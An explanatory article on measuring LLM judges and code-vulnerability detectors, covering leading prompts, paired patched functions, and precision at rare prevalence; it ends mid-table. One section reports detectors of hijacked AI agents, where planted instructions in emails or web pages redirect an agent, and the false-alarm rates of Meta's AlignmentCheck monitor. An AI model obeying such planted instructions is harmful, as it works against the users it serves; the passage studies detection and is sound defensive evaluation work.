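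Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge model-written comments on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, while one that accepted every comment would be right 92.5% of the time.

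If invalid comments are the class to detect, a judge at those limits has a recall of 25% and a false-positive rate of 4%, which gives a d′ of about 1.08 and a criterion of 1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any judge, but also 16.2% of the valid ones, which gives a d′ of 1.07 and a criterion of 0.45. It rejected more than twice the share of invalid comments that a judge at those limits would, but it also rejected more valid ones and was no better at telling the two apart.

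Other studies found the same leniency. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where models judge whether code has reproduced a chart correctly, one judge accepted 98.1% of the good charts but rejected only 9.4% of the bad ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against a list of required elements. It made few mistakes, but nearly all were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those present.

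Some judges are too strict instead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of systems that verify answers, cites a mathematics model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Prompts can also make a judge stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements, and found that the models rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for explanations and fixes. The longest prompt asked for a yes or no, followed by two more instructions that both began "If your answer was NO". This gave the model much more to do if it found a fault, though nothing in the prompt said that the code was faulty.

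"Yes-bias" can also mean either a preference for the word "yes" or a preference for one verdict. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates the two by asking 16 models whether an action was wise, then whether it was unwise or a mistake. Five models stayed cautious under both wordings, saying yes to "wise" 19–36% of the time and to the reversed questions 75–90% of the time. In four others, the favored verdict reversed with the question, as it would if they preferred the word "no".

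### Kinds of hint

Leading questions differ in how much they leave the model to work out. The examples below are about the FreeBSD flaw, the unchecked copy into a 128-byte buffer.

| What the hint does | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposes a flaw | "Find the vulnerability in this function" | What the flaw is and where, but not whether there is one |
| Names the type | "Check this function for buffer overflows" | Whether there is an overflow, and where |
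| Points to the place | "Look at the copy into the 128-byte buffer" | Whether that copy is safe |
| Supplies the decisive fact | "Nothing limits the length before the copy" | What follows from the fact |

AISLE's OpenBSD prompt named a type, and its FreeBSD prompt came close to pointing to the place.

A prompt that presupposes a flaw gives the model no information about the code, so it should mostly affect the criterion, meaning how readily the model reports a flaw. A hint about the flaw's type, its location or the decisive fact can help the model distinguish flawed code from sound code because it leaves less code and fewer possible errors to consider, but whoever supplies the hint has then done part of the detection.

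These more informative hints also make it harder to build a fair test. A tester who knows the answer can easily write an accurate hint for each flawed function. But a harmless function has no flaw to name or decisive fact to reveal, so the tester must invent a plausible false hint or leave harmless functions out.

### When the hints come from the system itself

Hints can be a fair part of a test, because many systems have an earlier stage that picks out suspicious places. If that stage will supply hints in real use, a test without them would understate what the system can do. But the test must also include hints for harmless items, at the same rate and with the same mistakes as the earlier stage would produce in practice.

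Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested models this way at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The company's code analyser had raised 433 alarms about three types of bug, and its reviewers had found 105 real and 328 false. Every item therefore came with a claim that the code had a bug, and only 24% of those claims were right. A model that agreed with every alarm would have removed none of the false ones. The best method, which combined language models with further analysis of the code, removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs.

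A hint may also give the model something to check, which complicates the findings of Shahriar and colleagues. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models vulnerable and repaired functions with true or fabricated notes about which operations had safety checks. If hints only changed how readily a model flags code, a false note that a check was missing should have produced more false alarms. Such notes did not significantly lower accuracy on repaired functions in any of 11 model configurations. One DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions with the false notes and 67% with true notes about the same operations. It tended to go to the line in question and find the check.

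False reassurance did more damage. When the notes claimed that a missing check was present, the same model's recall fell from 75% to 64%. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so the main problem seems to be that it didn't check the claims unless asked. They wrote the false notes themselves, and a commercial analyser's errors might be harder to spot. Still, their results suggest that tests of a whole system should include cases where the earlier stage wrongly clears an item.

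Changing the criterion can be the right response to a hint. To make the fewest errors overall, a detector should set its criterion at ln((1 − π)/π) / d′, where π is the prevalence. For the example detector, this is 0 when half the items are positive and 1.57 when 1% are. When an earlier stage raises the prevalence among the items it passes on, the next stage should therefore flag more readily. The labels in the anchoring experiment did not justify such a change, because the researchers attached the same label to vulnerable and repaired functions alike. Models also seem to adjust by the wrong amount. In *Represented but misread*, models not yet trained as assistants responded too weakly to a stated base rate, and some of the fully trained ones responded too strongly.

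### Wording a fair test

The simplest safeguard is to use the same wording for positives and negatives and to report recall and the false-positive rate for each wording. At least one wording should be neutral. For example, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers to a neutral question, whether a contract clause is "Valid" or "Void", with answers to "Is this clause valid?"

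Even when a question names both options, their order can bias the answer. In *Represented but misread*, changing the order moved the criterion by an average of 0.78, about as much as switching from gain to loss did for GPT 5.2. Testers can run both orders and compare the rates.

They should also choose the wording on one set of items and test it on another. Liu and Gao tried four instructions on 83 functions, and the best one raised accuracy under false reassurance by 18 points, with strong statistical support. On 66 new functions, the same instruction raised accuracy by 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

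Even with identical wording, a model can flag a vulnerable function for a reason unrelated to its flaw. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 judged safe under the neutral prompt but flagged when the prompt credited them to a senior security engineer. The model identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. In one of the five, a file with duplicate names could crash the program, but the model reported a pointer problem that didn't exist. A tester who scores only the verdict would count all nine as hits.

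Several evaluations therefore also score the reason given. The checklist in *From SFT to RL* (2026) requires a report to name the right type of flaw, cite the faulty lines and explain what triggers the flaw. *MetaVul* (2026), which tests detectors on vulnerable functions paired with repaired ones, counts only the first type of flaw a detector names, so a detector gains nothing by listing several guesses. Harmless items have to be scored just as strictly. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models look for answers that rely on an outdated clause. A catch counts only if the model identifies the right clause, and any finding on a matching correct answer counts as a false alarm.

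## What a test with one positive and no negatives can show

Neutral wording can't fix a test set that is too small or contains only one class. AISLE's first test of the FreeBSD flaw had both problems, because AISLE gave eight models one vulnerable function and no harmless code. More vulnerable functions would have reduced the uncertainty about recall, but they would not have measured false alarms.

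### Eight successes on one item

Suppose a detector flags all n positives in a test. If its recall is r and the trials are independent, the probability of that result was rⁿ. A perfect score is compatible with many values of r, but it makes the low ones implausible. By convention, the lower bound is the recall at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

lowest plausible recall = 0.05^(1/n)

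Statisticians call this an exact one-sided 95% bound.

| Perfect score | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 8 of 8 | 69% |
| 18 of 18 | 85% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the population the claim is about, and that one success doesn't make the next more likely. These assumptions don't hold when eight models are tested on the same bug and the claim is about bugs in general, because an easy bug lets them all succeed. If AISLE had picked its models at random from a larger group, the 69% would be a lower bound on the share of that group that can find this bug. Three successes in three runs of one model suggest that it finds this bug in at least 37% of runs. For recall across bugs, the sample is still one bug, so the lower bound is 5%. Even 5% is more than the test supports, because Fort chose a bug that Anthropic had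 already publicised instead of drawing one at random.

Two imaginary detectors each have a recall of 50%. The erratic one has a 50% chance of finding any bug each time it runs. The selective one always finds half of all bugs and never finds the other half. If a tester picks one bug at random and runs each detector on it eight times, the erratic detector gets a perfect score 0.4% of the time and the selective one 50% of the time. If the tester instead runs each detector once on each of eight randomly chosen bugs, both get a perfect score 0.4% of the time.

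Real models are partly selective. The models David and Gervais tested found the FreeBSD flaw far more often than the other bugs linked to Mythos. In *VulInstruct*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked 62 types of flaw by how often they occurred in a test set. Their detector found and correctly explained 38.4% of flaws of the 31 more common types, but 28.8% of flaws of the 31 rarer types.

Small samples can also make a model look better in one area than another. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, graded how well four models explained known flaws. GPT-4.1 Mini got full marks for correctness on all 15 C++ functions, compared with 158 of 173 in C and 56 of 63 in Python. By the formula above, 15 of 15 supports a rate of at least 82%, so the model may be no better at C++ than at C or Python. Lira and colleagues left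 C++ out of their statistical analysis for this reason.

### Precision "by construction"

The same study includes a large test with no negatives. The team collected 509 flaws that involve more than one function and asked each model whether the affected function was vulnerable. They kept only vulnerable functions, so a false positive was impossible. As they explain, accuracy then equals recall, and precision is 1.0 "by construction".

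Gemini 3 Flash flagged 402 of 408 functions as vulnerable when it saw only the function's own code. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.993. A program that printed "vulnerable" every time would have scored a perfect 1.0, higher than all four models. Lira and colleagues warn in their discussion of limitations that the results don't indicate performance on balanced data, but they report the high F1 scores in their abstract without that warning.

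The missing negatives also affect the study's main conclusion, that extra context often makes detection worse. On the same 237 functions, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 73.8% to 54.0% when the prompt included the functions that the target calls. The team suggest that the extra code acted as noise, but it may instead have raised the model's threshold for flagging a function, in which case false alarms would have fallen too.

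The graded explanations are better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right type, place and cause in 243 of 251 cases, which a program that flags every input could not do. Still, these flaws are public and may have been in the models' training data, and nobody tested the models on the repaired versions.

### MultiVer and the cost of a miss

In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) tested a system with and without negatives. MultiVer runs four agents that look for security flaws, incorrect behaviour, slow code and poor style, and it flags a function if the security or correctness agent raises a warning. On a set of 121 artificial samples, all of them vulnerable, it flagged 111 (91.7%). Rajan then tested it on 100 real vulnerable Python functions and 102 fixed ones. It flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable functions and 85.0% of the fixed ones.

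Changing MultiVer's settings moved the flagging rates for vulnerable and fixed functions together. With a weighted vote among its agents, it flagged 37.7% of the vulnerable functions and 35.3% of the fixed ones. When Rajan removed a step that retrieved similar examples, the rates rose to 92.0% and 94.1%. The values of d′, the measure of discrimination from the previous section, lie between −0.16 and 0.06. With about 100 functions in each class, these values are indistinguishable from zero.

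Rajan presented the 82.7% as a record for a system without task-specific training, 1.4 points above a specially trained GPT-3.5. That lead is one or two functions in 100. Rajan gave the uncertainty as ±0.6 points, but this measures only the variation between three runs on the same functions. A different sample of 100 functions could easily have changed the result by seven points.

Rajan defended the low precision by arguing that a missed flaw may lead to a breach, whereas a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. People do weigh these errors differently. Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026) note in *Seclens* that a security chief may want high recall for critical flaws while an engineering leader wants few false alarms. If misses do more harm than false alarms, it makes sense to lower the threshold at which a working detector raises an alarm.

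But the argument fails when the alarms carry no information. MultiVer flagged about 84% of the functions in the mixed test. An engineer who reviewed a random 84% would find just as many of the flaws and would save the $0.46 and 55 seconds that MultiVer spent on each function. If misses are serious enough to justify reviewing a random 84% of the code, they probably justify reviewing the rest.

Rajan attributes the false alarms mainly to small patches. When a fix adds only a validation call, both versions contain the dangerous operation, and the model flags both. The test didn't include ordinary harmless functions, so MultiVer might still be able to separate those from vulnerable ones.

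### Scoring a function and its patched twin together

The usual remedy for missing negatives in this field is to add patched twins and score each pair as a unit. It works as follows:

1. The tester finds a change that fixed a known flaw, and takes the function before the change as the positive and the function after it as the negative.
2. The detector judges each version separately, under the same prompt, without learning that the other exists.
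3. The tester sorts the two verdicts into one of four outcomes: both right, both flagged, both passed, or reversed, which means that the detector flagged the fixed version and passed the vulnerable one.
4. The tester subtracts the share of reversed pairs from the share with both right.

(*TREAT* departs from the second step. *TREAT* (2025) shows the model both versions at once, which lets it compare them. A scanner rarely has that advantage.)

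The subtraction corrects for lucky guesses. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each function with probability p. It gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p) and reverses them with the same probability, so its expected net score is zero. A coin toss, for example, gets 25% of pairs right and reverses 25%. The net score also equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of pairs with both right plus the share with both flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share with both flagged plus the share reversed, so the both-flagged share cancels.

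Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced the four outcomes and a test set called PrimeVul in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They paired 5,480 vulnerable functions with their fixed versions and kept only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. On the 564 test pairs, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning flagged only the vulnerable version in 12.9% of pairs, both versions in 54.3%, neither in 24.5%, and only the fixed version in 8.3%.

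Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than random guessing, which got 22.7% of the pairs right in their test. GPT-4's net score is slightly more favorable. It got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, a gap that chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 could tell the versions apart slightly, but it got few pairs right because it so often flagged both versions.

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole projects. Its test set, JitVul, covers 879 flaws and includes the surrounding code, so an agent can look up which functions call the target function and which functions the target calls. GPT-4o got 1.0% of pairs right with a plain prompt and only the function, and 17.6% as an agent with those lookup tools.

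Yet the agent's F1 score was 57.8, lower than the plain prompt's 66.0. The plain models flagged more functions, over 90% in some settings, so they had higher recall with similar precision, around 50%. On a test with only vulnerable functions, like that of Lira and colleagues, the agent would have looked worse than the plain models. Part of its gain on pairs may come from flagging less, because the chance of getting a pair right by flagging at random, p(1 − p), grows as the flagging rate p falls from near one towards a half. Yildiz and colleagues found that reversed pairs typically became more common as the share of correct pairs rose, which fits that explanation.

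They also report that, after a fix, models often made the mistake of scrutinising the new check and speculating about ways around it, much as several did with the patched FreeBSD function.

### Where pair scores stand now

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) report the broadest recent comparison in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They ran 68 models on 1,000 pairs of functions from several sources, asked each model about each function three times and took the majority verdict. The table gives six of their results, with a coin toss for comparison.

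| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 |
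| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Qwen3 8B, a small free model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed about six times as many, labeling the vulnerable function safe and the fixed one vulnerable. GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions, so it would have looked excellent on a test with only positives, but it also flagged 84% of the fixed ones.

For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the models gave both versions the same answer more often than they would have by guessing independently on each, so their answers must depend largely on the text the two versions share.

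The net score still depends partly on the criterion. A detector that flags nearly everything can have only a small gap between its two rates, even if it discriminates fairly well. Measured by d′, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 are about level, at 0.49 and 0.42. Publishing all four outcomes, as Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend, lets readers calculate either measure.

More elaborate systems have had mixed success. Zhu and colleagues gave models written rules drawn from past flaws and got up to 22.8% of PrimeVul pairs right. In one comparison, the rules produced 33 more true positives and 11 more false positives, most of them because the model didn't recognise that a patch had fixed the flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk found one published result far above the rest, in which a group of agents first worked out how the code should behave and then got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right.

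A detector can score low because of problems with the test. Ding and colleagues checked samples of the functions that several test sets label vulnerable. The labels were right for 86–92% of the sampled functions from PrimeVul, depending on the labelling method, but for only 36% of those from VulnPatchPairs, an older set of pairs that is still in use. If the version labelled vulnerable is actually harmless, a detector that correctly passes both versions is marked wrong on that pair. Other vulnerabilities depend on code outside the function, so even an expert couldn't judge the function alone. Nobody has measured how well people do on the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used.

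Length alone is also often enough to tell which version in a pair is vulnerable. Most patches add code, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs in that study, so a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable would rank most pairs correctly. A scanner that sees one function at a time can't apply this rule directly, but a detector trained on such pairs might learn to treat extra checks as a sign of safety. Testers can guard against this by reporting separate results for pairs of nearly equal length and for patches that remove code.

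### Twins are not typical harmless code

The patched version of a vulnerable function keeps most of what made the original look dangerous, such as a copy into a fixed buffer or a query built from user input. Most functions in a program contain neither, so a model's false-positive rate on patched functions will usually be much higher than its rate on the whole codebase.

PrimeVul lets us estimate the difference, because Ding and colleagues tested five smaller models on both the pairs and a full set of 25,216 harmless functions. After training on PrimeVul, these models flagged between 9% and 14% of the patched functions in the pairs. The models' published accuracy and F1 scores imply that they flagged only about 0.6–1.1% of the full harmless set.

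StarCoder2, one of these models, wrongly flagged 9.4% of the twins but about 0.64% of all harmless functions in the full set. The twins make up only 2% of those harmless functions but produced about a third of the model's false alarms. Its precision on the full set, where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable, works out at about 34%. Applying the false-positive rate from the twins to the full set would have predicted a precision of about 3.5%.

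Even the full set isn't a random sample of code, because its harmless functions come from the same changes that fixed the flaws. An estimate for a particular codebase needs negatives from that codebase. Twins are still worth including because they test whether the detector can recognise a repair, and a well-maintained program contains many old repairs. *AEGIS* (2026) and *ObliVul* (2026) both report pair outcomes as well as the usual scores for single functions. Results for twins and for ordinary code should stay separate, because a combined false-positive rate depends on how many of each the tester included.

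### No false alarms in n negatives

A detector may pass every negative in a test. The calculation is then the same as for a perfect score on positives. If the false-positive rate is f, the detector raises no alarm on n independent negatives with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the highest plausible rate is the one that makes this probability 5%:

highest plausible false-positive rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

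The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate enough with about 30 or more negatives, but the exact formula is better with fewer.

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 300 harmless functions. Its false-positive rate could still be about 1%. If one function in 100,000 is vulnerable and the detector never misses a flaw, scanning 100,000 functions would find one real flaw and could raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision could be as low as 0.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of negatives, again assuming perfect recall.

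| Negatives, none flagged | False-positive rate could be | Lowest precision if 1 in 1,000 is positive | Lowest precision if 1 in 100,000 is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 91% | 9% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99% | 50% |

These figures are worst cases rather than estimates. A detector with no false alarms in 300 may have a false-positive rate of one in a million, which would make its precision about 91% at the lower prevalence. The test can't distinguish that detector from one whose alarms are wrong 999 times in 1,000. One false alarm among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the false-positive rate from about 1% to 1.6%.

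Whether a false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how common flaws are. Ding and colleagues proposed judging detectors at a threshold where they flag no more than 0.5% of harmless functions, and their PrimeVul-trained models missed about 90% of the flaws at that threshold. A test on about 600 harmless functions with no false alarms would be enough to show that a detector meets this limit. But if one function in 100,000 is vulnerable, a rate of 0.5% means 500 false alarms for every real flaw.

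The negatives, like the positives, have to be independent draws from the population the detector will face. AISLE's 18 runs on the repaired FreeBSD function used only one negative, and 300 functions copied from the same template may provide little more evidence than one function would.

Large samples of negatives are easy to collect when positives are rare. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, almost everything in an unlabelled random sample is harmless, so the share the detector flags is a close upper estimate of its false-positive rate. A tester can run the detector on 300,000 functions from the code it will scan in practice and examine only the ones it flags.

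## Rare positives: how a high ROC score can go with mostly false alarms

A detector that scores items has a different recall and false-positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise these rates in one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A detector can have an AUROC close to 1 and still raise mostly false alarms. If the example detector's scores follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, its AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), or about 0.98. But its precision is only 15.4% when 1% of items are positive, and 1.8% when 0.1% are.

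### Two curves from one ranking

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the detector's threshold falls. The threshold starts above the highest score, where the detector flags nothing, and drops past one item at a time. Each positive it passes raises recall and moves the curve up, while each negative raises the false-positive rate and moves the curve to the right. Random scores produce a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it.

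The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same threshold sweep. Average precision summarises the curve as the mean of the precision measured each time the threshold passes a positive. With random scores, the flagged items contain about the same share of positives as the whole set, so the chance level is the prevalence.

Suppose ten items include two positives, which have the highest and third-highest scores. The first positive outscores all eight negatives and the second outscores seven, so 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.94. Precision is 1 at the first positive and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. If we replace each negative with ten that have nearly the same score, 150 of the 160 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is still 0.94. But ten negatives now outscore the second positive, so precision there drops to 2/12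 and average precision falls to 0.58.

False alarms and negatives have both grown tenfold, so the ROC curve, which plots false alarms as a share of negatives, stays the same. Precision falls because there are more false alarms but no more hits.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same effect in a simulation. At one threshold, the detector caught 500 of 1,000 positives and raised 160 false alarms on 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, it raised 1,600 false alarms. The point on the ROC curve stayed the same, but precision fell from about 76% to 24%.

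They also tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. In one test, only 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an area of 0.054 under its precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.008. Another program had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision-recall area, 0.106, because more of its top-ranked candidates were real.

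### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues measured how rarity affects detectors of hijacked AI agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The detectors examine records of finished sessions and flag suspicious ones for an analyst. The team also audited eleven earlier evaluations, and only four reported any measure that covers all thresholds.

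The main test used AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions. The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 others, of which 225 were hard negatives. Each detector's threshold was the score that caught 80% of the attacks in separate training data. Precision was then calculated for a setting where 2% of sessions are attacked.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Average precision at 2% | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
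|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.152 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and which tools the agent called | 0.879 | 0.232 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 0.382 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| A language model's judgment of each action | 0.856 | 0.089 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| The full text of the session | 0.999 | 0.984 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77.1% |
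| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.022 | – | – | 2.0% |

The detector in the second row has a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. In the test set, where half the sessions were attacked, its precision was about 80%. Attack shares in the audited evaluations ranged from 16% to 86%, and across that range its precision would vary from 44% to 96%.

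The language model in the fourth row has a higher AUROC than the behaviour detector in the first but a lower average precision, which means it ranks more harmless sessions near the top. At the thresholds the team used, however, the language model has the higher precision. Neither AUROC nor average precision can replace the precision at the threshold someone will use.

That language model was Llama 3.3 70B running AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. AlignmentCheck shows a model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It has its own decision rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong. Under that rule it flagged 84.7% of attacked sessions and 22.1% of the others. Among 100,000 sessions at a 2% attack rate, the calculation goes as follows:

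- 2,000 sessions are attacked, and the monitor flags 84.7% of them, or 1,694.
- 98,000 sessions are not attacked, and the monitor flags 22.1% of them, or 21,658.
- Precision is 1,694 / (1,694 + 21,658), or 7.3%.

Precision also depends on the mix of negatives, because the second detector in the table flags hard negatives far more often than ordinary sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary sessions and 3.9% if all were hard. The published 7.6% is for a mix in which 27% of the negatives are hard, a share that comes from the design of the test set, not from any real workplace.

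### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

The average precisions in the table are for a 2% attack rate, although half the test sessions were attacked. To get them, Abbasi and colleagues used Bayes' rule to recalculate precision at every threshold, then averaged the results:

average precision at π = Σ (rₖ − rₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ(π)

The thresholds run from highest to lowest. At threshold k, rₖ is the recall and precisionₖ(π) is the precision the detector would have at prevalence π. Each precision counts in proportion to the extra positives the detector catches at that threshold.

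The method comes from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*. It amounts to giving each false alarm in the test a weight, w:

precision = hits / (hits + w × false alarms)

w = (positives in the test / negatives in the test) × (1 − π) / π

For the AgentDrift test at 2% prevalence, w is (831/825) × (0.98/0.02), or about 49. The second detector had about 641 hits and 158 false alarms. Counting each false alarm 49 times gives the 7.6% in the table.

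A more obvious method is to discard attacked sessions until they make up only 2% of the test set. With 825 negatives, that would leave 17 of the 831 attacked sessions, and the result would depend heavily on which 17 were kept. Abbasi and colleagues discarded positives in an earlier version of their study, and the uncertainty interval for the second detector's average precision was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting.

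Discarding items at random makes the estimate noisier but doesn't make it consistently too high or too low. Siblini and colleagues created 1,000 samples by randomly discarding payments from a set of card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. The average result across the samples was very close to the value their formula gave.

Testers with few positives often discard negatives. Brabec and Machlica (2018) explain why in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, a realistic test set needs about 10,000 labelled negatives for every positive. Discarding negatives makes the measured precision too high, so Brabec and Machlica recommend adjusting it to the real prevalence.

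In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) advise keeping every item in a test set, even when it has more negatives than the target prevalence requires. They tested an image classifier on photographs of which one in 1,000 showed an agama, a kind of lizard. When they discarded negatives to raise the share of agamas to one in 100, the precision-recall curve varied considerably between random samples, even though each sample had about 5,000 images.

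Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each false alarm in the AgentDrift test would count about 1,000 times, so one more or one fewer could change the result a great deal. Abbasi and colleagues went no lower than 1% prevalence for average precision because their test sets were too small.

### The dispute over the two curves

Many researchers took work like Saito and Rehmsmeier's to mean that average precision is always the better score when positives are rare. Two papers challenged that view in 2024.

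Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, dispute the common claim that rarity inflates AUROC. In their simulations, a detector's AUROC stayed the same whether positives made up half the items or 1%, as it should, because the detector had not changed. The same point on its ROC curve could correspond to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99 negatives per positive. They argue that anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the ROC curve. They also found that subtracting the chance level from average precision, or dividing by it, doesn't make scores from different test sets comparable. Reweighting avoids this problem by correcting the precision at each threshold before averaging.

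McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ (AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve). Set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen positive. Let f be the false-positive rate there and q the share of all items that the detector flags. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of f

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (f / q)

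At high thresholds the detector flags few items, so q is small, and dividing by q gives each false alarm more weight. AUPRC therefore depends mostly on the top of the ranking, while AUROC weights mistakes equally wherever they occur in the ranking.

In another ranking of ten items, the two positives come second and last, so the AUROC is 7/16 and average precision is 0.35. Swapping either the top two items or the bottom two corrects one mistake and raises the AUROC to 8/16. However, the top swap raises average precision to 0.60, while the bottom swap raises it only to 0.36.

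Whether the top of the ranking deserves extra weight depends on what people will do with the scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are expensive and only the best candidates go forward, as when choosing molecules for drug trials. They recommend AUROC where misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, or where nobody yet knows how people will use the model. They argue that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC, and they found 424 papers claiming that it is, 167 of them without a citation.

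They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, choosing changes by their effect on AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In one version, it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Results on real data were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when they differed more. Similarly, a developer who tunes a code scanner by AUPRC could improve it on common flaws and neglect rare ones.

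But half of the ROC plot covers false-positive rates above 50%, where an analyst would have to examine more than half of all harmless items. Brabec and colleagues argue that such irrelevant regions can dominate AUROC, so they favour the area under the precision-recall curve when positives are rare, provided the tester states the prevalence.

McDermott and colleagues focus mainly on choosing between models, and they point out that how high a score looks is irrelevant to that choice. But it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to install a detector, who needs to know how many alarms will be false. Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows this, because both average over thresholds that the detector won't use. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for this reason, and instead maximizes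 recall while keeping the share of false detections below a set limit.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A practical alternative is to report recall at a small, fixed false-positive rate, such as 1% or the 0.5% that Ding and colleagues proposed for code. The result doesn't depend on the test set's prevalence, and readers can use it to calculate precision for any prevalence they expect.

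Richardson and colleagues suggest a related measure, the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is below 10%. That limit is too high when positives are very rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 10% means at least 100 false alarms for every hit.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many negatives because the estimate's reliability depends on the number of false alarms. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a rate of 0.1% measured on 10,000 negatives, which means only ten false alarms. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. For a detector with 60% recall at a prevalence of 0.1%, precision could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%.

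The relative error in the estimated false-alarm rate shrinks with the square root of the number of false alarms observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 100 false alarms.

| False-positive rate | Negatives needed for about 100 false alarms | False alarms expected among AgentDrift's 825 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 4 |
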